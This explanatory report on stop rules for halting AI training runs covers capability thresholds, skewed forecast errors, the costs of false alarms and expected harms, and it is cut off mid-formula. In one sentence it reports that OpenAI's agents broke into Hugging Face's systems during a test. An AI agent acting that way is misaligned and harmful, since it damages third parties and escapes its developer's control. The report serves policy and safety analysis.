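# Decision rules for halting AI training when forecast errors are asymmetric and skewed

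## The decision to continue or stop a training run

A training run is one continuous effort to train an AI model, which its developer can start, pause or stop. The largest runs use enormous numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer can forecast what the finished model will be able to do, but nobody knows exactly until the run ends. If the developer forecasts that the model may become dangerously good at something, such as breaking into computer systems, before protections are ready, it must decide whether to continue. A rule for that decision must combine the forecast, which may be wrong, with the harms of stopping unnecessarily and of continuing when it is unsafe, which may be very unequal.

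Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. It learns through small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This phase has grown large enough that a developer may have to decide separately whether to continue or stop it.

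### What a developer can forecast

The easiest quantity to forecast is the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions during pretraining. Engineers can track it throughout a run and extrapolate it from smaller runs. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and lower is better on both. People worry about what a model with a low loss can do, not about the loss itself. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's data falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki admits in the same passage that he does not know what those capabilities will be and that today's tests may not cover them.

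Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces Pachocki's own list of the measure's weaknesses, which explains why a good forecast of loss can accompany a bad forecast of ability. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses gains from outside pretraining. For example, a model becomes drastically more capable when it writes out its reasoning before answering, but its perplexity doesn't fall. Loss also has a floor, at an unknown level, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will go with larger leaps in intelligence.

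A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model completes, measures real ability more directly than loss does, and a test of a specific dangerous capability is more direct still. But Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observes that a model may pass tests in a controlled environment and still be unable to increase real-world risk. Easy tests are informative mainly when the model fails them. A model that cannot answer questions about biological weapons is surely unable to guide an amateur through making one, while a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model lead an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing such a weapon. A stop rule requires a forecast of real ability, and predicting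 the score from loss and then ability from the score introduces error at each step.

Before the run starts, the developer has only the forecast. During the run, it can also test the partly trained model and decide again whether to continue. A point at which it does this is called a checkpoint, a word engineers also use for the copy of the weights saved at that point. Test results narrow the range of likely abilities, but the developer still needs the forecast because the rest of the run will add ability and the testers may fail at elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do.

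### What a capability threshold is for

A capability threshold, T, is a level of dangerous ability above which stronger safeguards must already be in place. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all built their safety frameworks around such thresholds. In Karnofsky's formulation, the developer commits to having mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if necessary. For example, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the company's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

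Forecasting is necessary because some safeguards must already be in place when a model reaches a capability threshold. Karnofsky points out that a developer needs no threshold for a safeguard that is quick and cheap, and can adopt it as soon as the risk looks plausible. Thresholds are for safeguards that take long preparation, such as security strong enough to keep determined thieves from stealing the weights. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use the term "evidence dilemma" for the resulting difficulty that work on safeguards has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capability that calls for them. Their answer is to translate each threshold into a measurable test score, forecast when models will reach that score, and prepare on that schedule.

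Finishing the run and locking the model away until the safeguards are ready would be enough for some dangers, but not for all of them. Someone could steal the model before its release, and it could do damage during its own training and testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month later, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

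### The four outcomes

Suppose the safeguards for a threshold are not yet ready. The developer can continue or halt training, and the finished model either would or would not cross the threshold.

| | The model would stay below T | The model would cross T |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | Correct continuation: the developer gets its model and nobody is exposed to the danger | Missed threshold: a dangerous ability exists without the required safeguards |
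| **Halt** | False alarm: the developer loses time and money for nothing | Correct halt: the developer pays for the delay and avoids the danger |

If the safeguards are ready, the right-hand column loses its sting, which is why "halt" so often means "wait until the safeguards catch up".

A correct halt and a false alarm are hard to tell apart afterwards. A developer that continues will more or less find out what its model can do, but one that halts for good never learns whether the run would have crossed the threshold. Its critics and defenders can therefore dispute whether the halt was necessary, and only resuming the run later, with the safeguards in place, can settle the question.

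### Not starting, pausing and ending

"Halting" covers three actions, and they differ in what they cost and in how far a developer can take them back.

A developer can decline to start a training run. Anthropic did this when it postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The developer can easily reverse this decision by starting the run later. It is also the safest of the three options, because no new model exists for anyone to steal or misuse. But the developer cannot recover the lost time, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

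A developer can pause a training run at a checkpoint. Engineers save the weights and the state of the training process, then later resume from the same point, as OpenAI did on 1 October 2026 after a pause described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause is also reversible but has drawbacks, including idle chips or the trouble of finding them other work. Unlike not starting, it leaves the model with the ability it has already reached. If the partly trained model has crossed the threshold, a pause comes too late to prevent that, and the developer must guard a dangerous file.

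Ending the run means giving up on finishing the model. The developer can undo this decision if it keeps the weights, which makes an ended run hard to distinguish from a pause with no set end date. If it deletes the weights, it can get the model back only by paying for the training again.

Continuing can be the least reversible choice. A developer can delete a model it has trained past the threshold, but it cannot delete a stolen copy or undo an attack. Withholding a finished model from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT‑6.1 Astra, is a separate decision. It can prevent misuse by customers, but any dangerous ability already exists by then.

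A developer may also halt because it cannot measure the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which the AI company Magic promised to halt further development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready. Under this policy, Magic would halt because it was uncertain about the threshold, without forecasting that a model would cross it.

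### Why the best estimate is not enough

The simplest stop rule compares the best estimate of the finished model's capability with the threshold and halts the run if the estimate is higher. This rule ignores how widely the possible results are spread around the estimate. A developer could picture that spread by drawing a thousand possible results of the run, all equally likely given what the developer knows, as dots above a line on which capability increases to the right. The dots would pile up where the result is more likely to fall, forming a picture of a probability distribution.

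The median is the point on the line with 500 dots on either side, and it is a natural candidate for the "best estimate". Quantiles extend this idea to other splits. The 99th percentile, for example, has 990 dots to its left and 10 to its right, so the outcome exceeds it 1% of the time. A quantile far to the right, like this one, is an upper quantile.

The shape of a distribution matters as much as its center. The normal distribution, or bell curve, is symmetric, and its values thin out quickly on both sides. A distribution is skewed if it stretches further in one direction than in the other. It has a heavy upper tail if its high values thin out slowly, so that a few remain at distances where a bell curve with the same center would have practically none. Skew and heavy tails often occur together, but a symmetric distribution can have heavy tails on both sides.

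Suppose the threshold is 75 on a capability scale with no upper limit, and three invented forecasts all have a median of 50. The first is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The second has the same lower half, but every value above 50 is twice as far from the median as in the first. The third is a symmetric, heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), scaled so that its middle half covers the same range as the first forecast's, from about 43 to 57.

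| Forecast | Median | 99th percentile | Dots above 75, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 50 | 73 | 6 |
| Skewed upwards | 50 | 97 | 106 |
| Heavy tails | 50 | 90 | 33 |

A developer that looks only at the median would continue in all three cases, because the median is 25 points below the threshold. Yet the chance of crossing the threshold is well under 1% in the first case and more than 10% in the second. Using the mean, the other common meaning of "best estimate", hardly helps, since the mean of the skewed forecast is only 54. Whether the skewed or the heavy-tailed forecast is more worrying depends on how far away the threshold is. At 75, the heavy-tailed forecast looks much milder than the skewed one, but beyond 110 it has about three dots, while the skewed forecast has about one and the bell curve has none.

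Developers sometimes reason from the upper tail of a forecast rather than the median. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that early tests of its Astra model were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and it tightened its controls before reaching a conclusion. It did not attach a probability to this judgement. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. They do not put this in statistical terms, but in effect they assume that the most extreme upper-tail outcomes are unlikely. The assumption covers only general capabilities, so a narrow dangerous skill might still jump.

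### Unequal costs and lopsided errors

There are two independent reasons for caution: missing a threshold may do far more harm than a false alarm, and forecast errors may be skewed. A forecast error here is the run's actual capability minus its forecast capability, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

A missed threshold and a false alarm can do unequal harm even when forecast errors are symmetric. If a missed threshold is R times as harmful as a false alarm, then in the simplest case a developer should halt once the probability of crossing the threshold exceeds 1/(1+R). If R is 99, the limit is 1%, and the developer with the bell-curve forecast, whose chance of crossing is 0.6%, may continue. If R is 999, the limit falls to 0.1%, and the same developer should halt even though the forecast is unchanged.

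Errors can equally be skewed when the costs are the same. With R at 1 the limit is one half, and since every forecast with a median below the threshold has less than an even chance of crossing, the developer may continue in all three cases. The long upper tail makes no difference at all. (This assumes that a missed threshold costs the same however far the model overshoots. If the damage grows with the overshoot, the tail starts to count even here.)

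Skew is also different from bias. A forecaster whose estimates are always five points too low has bias but no skew, and can correct the bias by adding five points to each estimate. Adding a constant doesn't remove skew, because it shifts the distribution of errors without changing its shape.

The two reasons for caution reinforce each other. Because one kind of error does more harm than the other, the developer has to use an upper quantile of the forecast instead of the median, and skew and heavy tails determine how far above the median that quantile is. At an R of 99, the developer should use the 99th percentile, which is 23 points above the median for the bell curve, 40 for the heavy-tailed forecast and 47 for the skewed one. If the threshold is 25 points above the median, the developer with the bell-curve forecast may continue and the other two should halt, even though all three would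 give the same best estimate.

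## How large capability forecast errors are, and which way they lean

Developers have published only a few forecasts of their own large models, but researchers have tested forecasting methods on hundreds of smaller training runs. The results give a fair idea of the typical error, but a much poorer idea of the rare large errors that a cautious stop rule has to allow for, and of how many of those are underestimates.

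### From small runs to a forecast

To forecast a large run, a developer first trains a series of much smaller models in the same way and records the final loss of each. The losses usually fall along a smooth curve as compute grows, compute being the total number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOPs). In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used the curve

L(C) = a·C^b + c

where L is the final loss, C is compute, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the small runs. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the floor that the loss approaches. OpenAI's engineers extended the curve to GPT-4's compute, at least 10,000 times that of any model in the fit. They made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using its partial results, and the final loss landed very close to the curve.

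The developer still has to turn the loss into a test score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this in two steps for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained small models using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs. It first fitted a line relating compute to the models' loss on a benchmark's correct answers, which is lower when a model gives those answers a higher probability. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly, adding data from the older Llama 2 models to cover higher levels of ability. The curve is S-shaped because scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and flatten out near 100%. The final model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models.

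A direct forecast skips the loss and fits the score to compute. OpenAI did this for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple extended the approach to twelve benchmarks in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). Their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

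where Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times the compute would halve −log Q. A model scoring 25% would then rise to 50%, and another tenfold increase would take it to 71%.

### Where the errors come from

The trend may change beyond the range of the small runs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a training run and used them to forecast scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further on. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, all the curves fitted the early scores closely, but the curve based on loss overshot the true later score by roughly 9 percentage points. A measure designed for the task missed by only 0.3 points, although on another test, BoolQ, it did no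 better than compute alone.

Gains seen in small models can also nearly disappear in large ones. Meta found that finishing training with practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, raised its 8-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark by 24% but barely changed the 405-billion-parameter model's score. A forecaster who assumed the same gain for both would have overestimated the larger model's score.

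Predicting task scores from loss adds further error. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that a simple linear law fitted closely on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. The relationship also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one question-answering task, models trained on one body of text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages.

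The 39% is the share of tasks with tidy trends, not a success rate for forecasts, and it doesn't measure how many points a forecast would miss by. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods may overcome the problem.

Choosing better text for measuring the loss may be one such method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) ranked models by loss and by average benchmark score. Agreement between the two rankings was 42% with loss measured on held-out training documents and 93% with loss measured on a selected set of benchmark data. Because that set was chosen after the first result was known, the higher figure may be optimistic for abilities that the paper's benchmarks don't cover.

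Multiple-choice scores pose a particular forecasting problem, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probabilities that models assign to wrong answers. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%, it will get the question right when the other three options have 20% each, but wrong when one of them has 50%. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the probability of the correct option and how the rest is divided among the wrong ones.

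Sudden gains are even harder to forecast. One clear example is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given a forecast that was much too low.

Most published forecasts stop at the end of pretraining, so they leave out later reinforcement learning and the tools a finished model can use. In 2023, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning from human feedback had no significant effect on GPT-4's exam results. Reinforcement learning can now be a large training run in itself, so a developer can't assume the effect will still be small. Krajewski and colleagues note that their formula may need to be extended to cover later training. Because later training mostly adds ability, leaving it out makes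 forecasts too low, although a developer that knows the usual gain can add it in.

Weak elicitation also makes a model look less able than it is. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, gave models up to 511 worked examples before each question and found that the first few raised scores considerably. Allowing a model several attempts at a programming problem has a similar effect. If testers use the same weak methods on small and large models, the forecast may match the large model's score almost perfectly while both understate what that model could do with better elicitation.

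Finally, the developer may be unsure whether the real danger begins at the test score it set as the threshold T. The stop rule depends on the gap between ability and threshold, so uncertainty about either widens the range of possible gaps. The earlier bell-curve forecast had a standard deviation of 10 and a threshold 25 points above the median. If the threshold is equally uncertain, and the two errors are independent and normal, the standard deviation of the gap is about 14. The chance of crossing then rises from 0.6% to almost 4%, although neither best guess has changed.

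### The size of a typical error

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of forecasting scores on 66 tasks, using the first 20% of each training run to forecast scores for the rest. Logistic scaling laws, which use an S-shaped curve to turn loss into a score, were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. Their own method, a small neural network trained on the score histories of other models, was off by an average of 1.99 points.

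A developer would need to adjust both figures before using them. The researchers gave the logistic laws the true loss at each later point, so the 3.56 excludes the error from forecasting the loss, which a real developer would also have to do. The logistic laws' error was also about four times higher on unfamiliar model families than on repeats of familiar training runs with a different random seed. A frontier run usually differs in some way from all earlier runs, so the larger error is probably more relevant. The neural network did better on unfamiliar families, but the largest model in the test had only 12 billion parameters.

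Krajewski and colleagues found errors of a similar size with their direct formula. They fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. When they compared methods, the direct formula's error averaged 1.5 points, and that of the two-step method with an S-shaped curve averaged 4.7. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

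But their forecasts reached only a short way ahead, while the GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts extrapolated by factors of a thousand or more. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. That is sensible for ordinary benchmarks, but it leaves the method with no data to fit when no small model shows the ability yet, which may well be the case for a dangerous ability.

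A low average error doesn't rule out a few very large ones. If a hundred forecasts each miss by 2 points, their average error is 2 points. The average is the same if 98 of them miss by 1 point and two miss by 51. The second set would be far more dangerous to rely on, especially if both large misses were underestimates.

The usual error measures don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of how to make benchmarks more reliable, uses a typical one, the distance between the forecast and the true score divided by the true score. Because the distance is always positive, a forecast 10 points too high counts the same as one 10 points too low. Hu and Krajewski and their colleagues also report their main errors without a sign, and the largest values they publish are averages for whole benchmarks, not single misses. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge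 that they focus on mean errors and do not provide calibrated prediction intervals.

Hu and colleagues do provide intervals. Their network estimates five quantiles of the future score, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and that range contained 77.6% of the true scores, close to the intended 80%. This is good evidence that a forecaster can measure ordinary uncertainty. But the figure doesn't separate scores above the range from scores below it, and the network estimates nothing above the 90th percentile. The results therefore don't help a developer that needs the 99th percentile, such as one with a cost ratio of 99.

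### Which way forecasts for single runs missed

OpenAI and Meta both disclosed the direction of their forecast errors, but neither stated the size in the text. OpenAI sorted the HumanEval problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast, so the error was negative. Meta's forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, slightly underestimated the final model's performance, which is a small positive error.

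OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models solve such problems so rarely that their pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate. A dangerous ability that hasn't appeared yet is more like those 15 problems than the easy ones, so forecasting it requires other tools, such as extreme value statistics. Both companies also chose which forecasts to publish, and a company has little reason to publish a bad one.

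Academic studies show the direction of a few more errors, and the results are mixed. The HellaSwag forecast that missed by 9 points was too high. In an example Hu and colleagues plotted for an easier set of science questions, the logistic law was too high for a model with 150 million parameters and too low for one with a billion.

Montgomery and colleagues fitted a direct formula, which also accounts for prompt length, to 12 versions of two Llama 2 models, then used it to forecast the scores of five other models. They published a full table of the signed errors (actual score minus forecast, in points out of 100), with the models in order of compute.

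| Model | Compute compared with the fitted models | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Less | +6.6 | +26.0 | +5.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Less | +5.7 | +0.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | More | +6.9 | +5.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | More | −0.2 | −3.1 | −2.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | More | +2.4 | −9.9 | −5.4 |

The errors average 5.9 points in size, but the largest underestimate is 26 points, while the largest overestimate is less than 10. At first sight, this is the pattern a cautious developer would fear.

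The 26-point miss, however, was for a model trained with less compute than the fitted models, whereas a developer planning a large run extrapolates to more compute. For the three models with more compute, four errors are positive and five are negative, the average forecast is about half a point too high, and the largest miss is an overestimate. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that their formula tends to underestimate models with little compute and slightly overestimate those with a lot. Four of the five models also come from different families than the fitted ones, so the errors partly reflect differences in data and design. Fifteen errors from five models are too few to show the shape of the error distribution's tail.

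### Forecasts for the whole field

Errors in forecasts of when the field as a whole will reach a score don't directly measure how wrong a forecast for a single run will be. A developer forecasting its own run knows roughly how much compute it will use and how it will train the model. Someone forecasting the best score in the world next year also has to guess how much companies will spend, what methods they will invent and what they will release. But errors in field-wide forecasts do include the effects of new training methods, tools and better elicitation, which the scaling studies mostly leave out.

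The clearest recent miss was on the hard problems in a competitive programming benchmark. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model solved none of them without external tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. The problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the institute will count the result as at least 33%, so the 2026 forecast was at least 19 points too low.

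The institute had already reported in September 2025 that domain experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it has collected such forecasts on a large scale since 2022, when it brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to predict risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

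Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress by much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The medians were about right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and for FrontierMath, which consists of very difficult mathematics problems. They were fairly close for OSWorld, which tests computer use, and for SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software. But the median was 20 points too low for Cybench, which tests hacking skills and is the benchmark of the five that bears most directly on a dangerous capability.

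Epoch AI suggests that respondents probably missed on Cybench partly because they stressed how hard the benchmark was instead of extrapolating the existing trend. If so, forecasters could reduce such errors by extrapolating, which a developer already does when it fits curves to its own models.

The measured size of a forecast error can depend on how thoroughly someone has looked for the best score. Epoch AI first reported the best 2025 score on OSWorld as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. This 6.3-point correction is larger than the average errors that Hu and colleagues found.

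The percentage scale also exaggerates how lopsided the errors are. A forecast of 14% can be at most 14 points too high, but up to 86 points too low. When forecasters predict low scores on hard new benchmarks, their largest errors will therefore tend to be underestimates, even if their view of the pace of progress is unbiased. The reverse is true near the top of the scale, where a forecast of 95% has far more room to be too high than too low. OpenAI's overestimate on its easiest HumanEval problems fits that pattern.

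### How much upward skew the evidence supports

The field forecasts give reasonable evidence of bias, though bias does not imply skew. Typical forecasts were too low on at least five benchmarks (LiveCodeBench Pro, MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and Cybench), and Epoch AI found no comparably large overestimate among its five benchmarks. But these misses are not independent, since a general acceleration in AI would push several benchmarks past their forecasts at once.

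An upward skew would show up as a few underestimates much larger than any overestimate. Epoch AI's results fit this pattern, with four medians close to the outcome and one 20 points too low. The full table from Montgomery and colleagues fits it too. But Epoch AI's pattern depends on one benchmark in one year, and the pattern in the Montgomery table disappears when the comparison is limited to models larger than those in the fit. Stop rules apply to single large runs, and no published set of signed errors for such runs is big enough to show an upward skew.

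There is still a good argument for expecting a long upper tail. Reinforcement learning, new tools and better elicitation usually add ability, probably a little in most runs and a great deal in a few. That unevenness would produce the tail, whereas an equal gain in every run would only bias the forecasts. Breakthroughs also lengthen the tail when small models score close to zero. However, gains in small models sometimes fail to carry over to large ones, and curves fitted early in training can overshoot. The case for skew is therefore strongest for abilities that small models barely show, and weakest for familiar skills on which the developer has many earlier results.

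It is reasonable to assume some upward skew for a dangerous new ability, but the margin depends on how much, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Developers would provide better evidence if they registered forecasts of dangerous abilities before every large run and later published all the errors, with their signs. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large runs began, and hoped others would adopt the same goal.

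## What a false alarm and a missed threshold cost

So far, the cost ratio R has been a number chosen for convenience. To set it realistically, a developer has to estimate the costs of a false alarm and a missed threshold. Company accounts now allow a rough estimate of the first, but the second is harder to estimate because it depends mostly on disasters that have never happened.

### Idle chips, staff and late revenue

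Idle computing is the easiest cost of a false alarm to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use. That $5.93 billion works out to about $230 million a week, so leaving all of that computing idle for six weeks, the length of Anthropic's postponement, would waste about $1.4 billion. Many of the computing contracts also require minimum payments "regardless of actual usage", as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

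The chips need not stand idle, however. Anthropic can switch them from training to serving customers, because it runs its computing as a single pool and customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar of computing that served paying customers. Extra chips would probably earn less than that average, but a pause might still bring in money in the short term. The main drawback of a pause is that it delays the next model.

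Staff and restart costs are smaller. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Even if each cost $1 million a year, a high guess, paying all of them for six weeks would cost about $600 million, and most of them would have other work to do during a pause. Restarting means repeating any unsaved computation and getting thousands of chips to work together again.

Delayed revenue can cost more. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. If all of this growth came from new models and a halt delayed the whole sequence of models by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower, a loss of $2.6 billion per quarter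 until the company caught up. The true figure is probably lower, because existing models also win new customers.

Adding the $1.4 billion to the $2.6 billion would be double counting. Anthropic pays for the chips whether or not it halts, so it loses the revenue that the training would have led to. If it can rent extra chips to make up the lost time, it instead pays roughly the hardware figure, or somewhat more, since short-term computing costs more per unit. For a company of Anthropic's size, $2 billion is a reasonable round estimate of the cost of a six-week false alarm.

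Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the postponement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from TechTrenches, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost nothing.

### Abandoning a run

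Giving up a run for good costs more than pausing it. A few years ago, the computing for a run was affordable. In a post covered by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". Developers rarely publish the cost of a single run today, but a run that took half of Anthropic's training and research computing for three months, at the rate of early 2026, would cost about $1.5 billion.

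In deciding whether to halt, the developer should count the cost of getting an equally good model some other way. The money already spent should not count, because neither halting nor continuing recovers it. Early in a run there is little to repeat, so halting costs little more than never having started. Near the end, the developer would have to repeat almost everything and would fall months behind.

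| | Six-week pause | Run abandoned after three months, then repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Up to $1.4 billion idle, less if the chips serve customers | About $1.5 billion to repeat the run |
| Revenue | Up to $2.6 billion for each quarter of lag | Up to $5.2 billion for each quarter of lag |
| Lead over rivals | Six weeks | Three months, perhaps the entire lead |

The revenue figures again assume that all growth comes from new models. As before, the rows overlap, so the columns have no meaningful total.

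### Being believed the next time

A false alarm may also make people less willing to believe the next one. In February 2025, Anthropic had a false alarm that did little harm. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes how its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and the company released it slightly late. The alarm delayed a release rather than a training run, and the staff settled the question quickly and mostly in private.

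Public halts are harder on a developer's reputation, and a good stop rule will produce many that look foolish. At an R of 99, a developer with a hundred runs, each with just over a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, should halt all of them, and about 99 of those halts will be false alarms. That record makes the developer look alarmist, even though it made no mistake.

Some people already hear it that way. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) recounts how, in October 2025, the White House official David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to capture regulators, though Albergotti thought Clark's fears were sincere. TechTrenches complains instead that outsiders never saw the original start date of the run Anthropic postponed and won't see when it begins, so they can't check that it was delayed.

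Lost credibility is hard to measure, but a developer can limit the damage by publishing its estimated probability of danger with each halt. If the danger doesn't appear, that doesn't discredit a halt announced at a 2% risk, though it might discredit one announced as a narrow escape.

### What delay costs everyone else

A false alarm causes losses beyond the developer's own, because it also keeps a useful model from everyone who would have benefited from it. Some economists and philosophers think these wider losses could be enormous.

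The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the boldest version of the argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary mortality. He answers the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it by replying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*). His models allow for progress in safety, discounting of the future, and diminishing value from extra years of life, and they still suggest that people alive today should often accept a high probability of catastrophe.

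Suppose that someone has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence will either kill them at once or give them 1,000 years. If they care only about expected years of life, they should accept up to a 96% chance of death, since a 4% chance of 1,000 years is worth 40 years. If the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length, the limit is still 80%.

The decision to halt is only about whether to wait, not whether to build superintelligence at all. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved every one of them, then postponing it by six weeks raises each living person's chance of death by an average of 0.08 percentage points. By this estimate, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability that everyone dies by more than 0.08 percentage points. That reduction is easy to achieve if people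 use the delay well, but hard if they accomplish nothing with it.

Halting one company's run for six weeks would postpone superintelligence by less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in his group's model, Anthropic's postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the benefits are delayed by the same amount, the bar falls to about 0.005 percentage points.

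All of these figures count only people who are alive now. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he set aside the impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, and that other important factors would matter to an overall verdict. In the comments, he said he would not argue that this stance was the correct one. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will count extinction as a far greater loss and will wait for much smaller reductions in risk, but the risk they accept need not be zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* expresses surprise at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while stressing that such estimates are very speculative.

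Bostrom's conclusion about timing matters more for a stop rule than his tolerance for risk. For many settings of his models, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). This favors finishing the run and then pausing, which is good advice only if the finished model can do little harm during the pause.

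### The expected harm of crossing

A model that crosses the threshold may not hurt anyone, so the cost of a missed threshold is the expected harm. This is the probability of each harm that crossing could lead to, multiplied by its size and summed over all the possible harms.

For misuse by people, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break this down further. For each kind of attack they write

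expected harm = N × P × h

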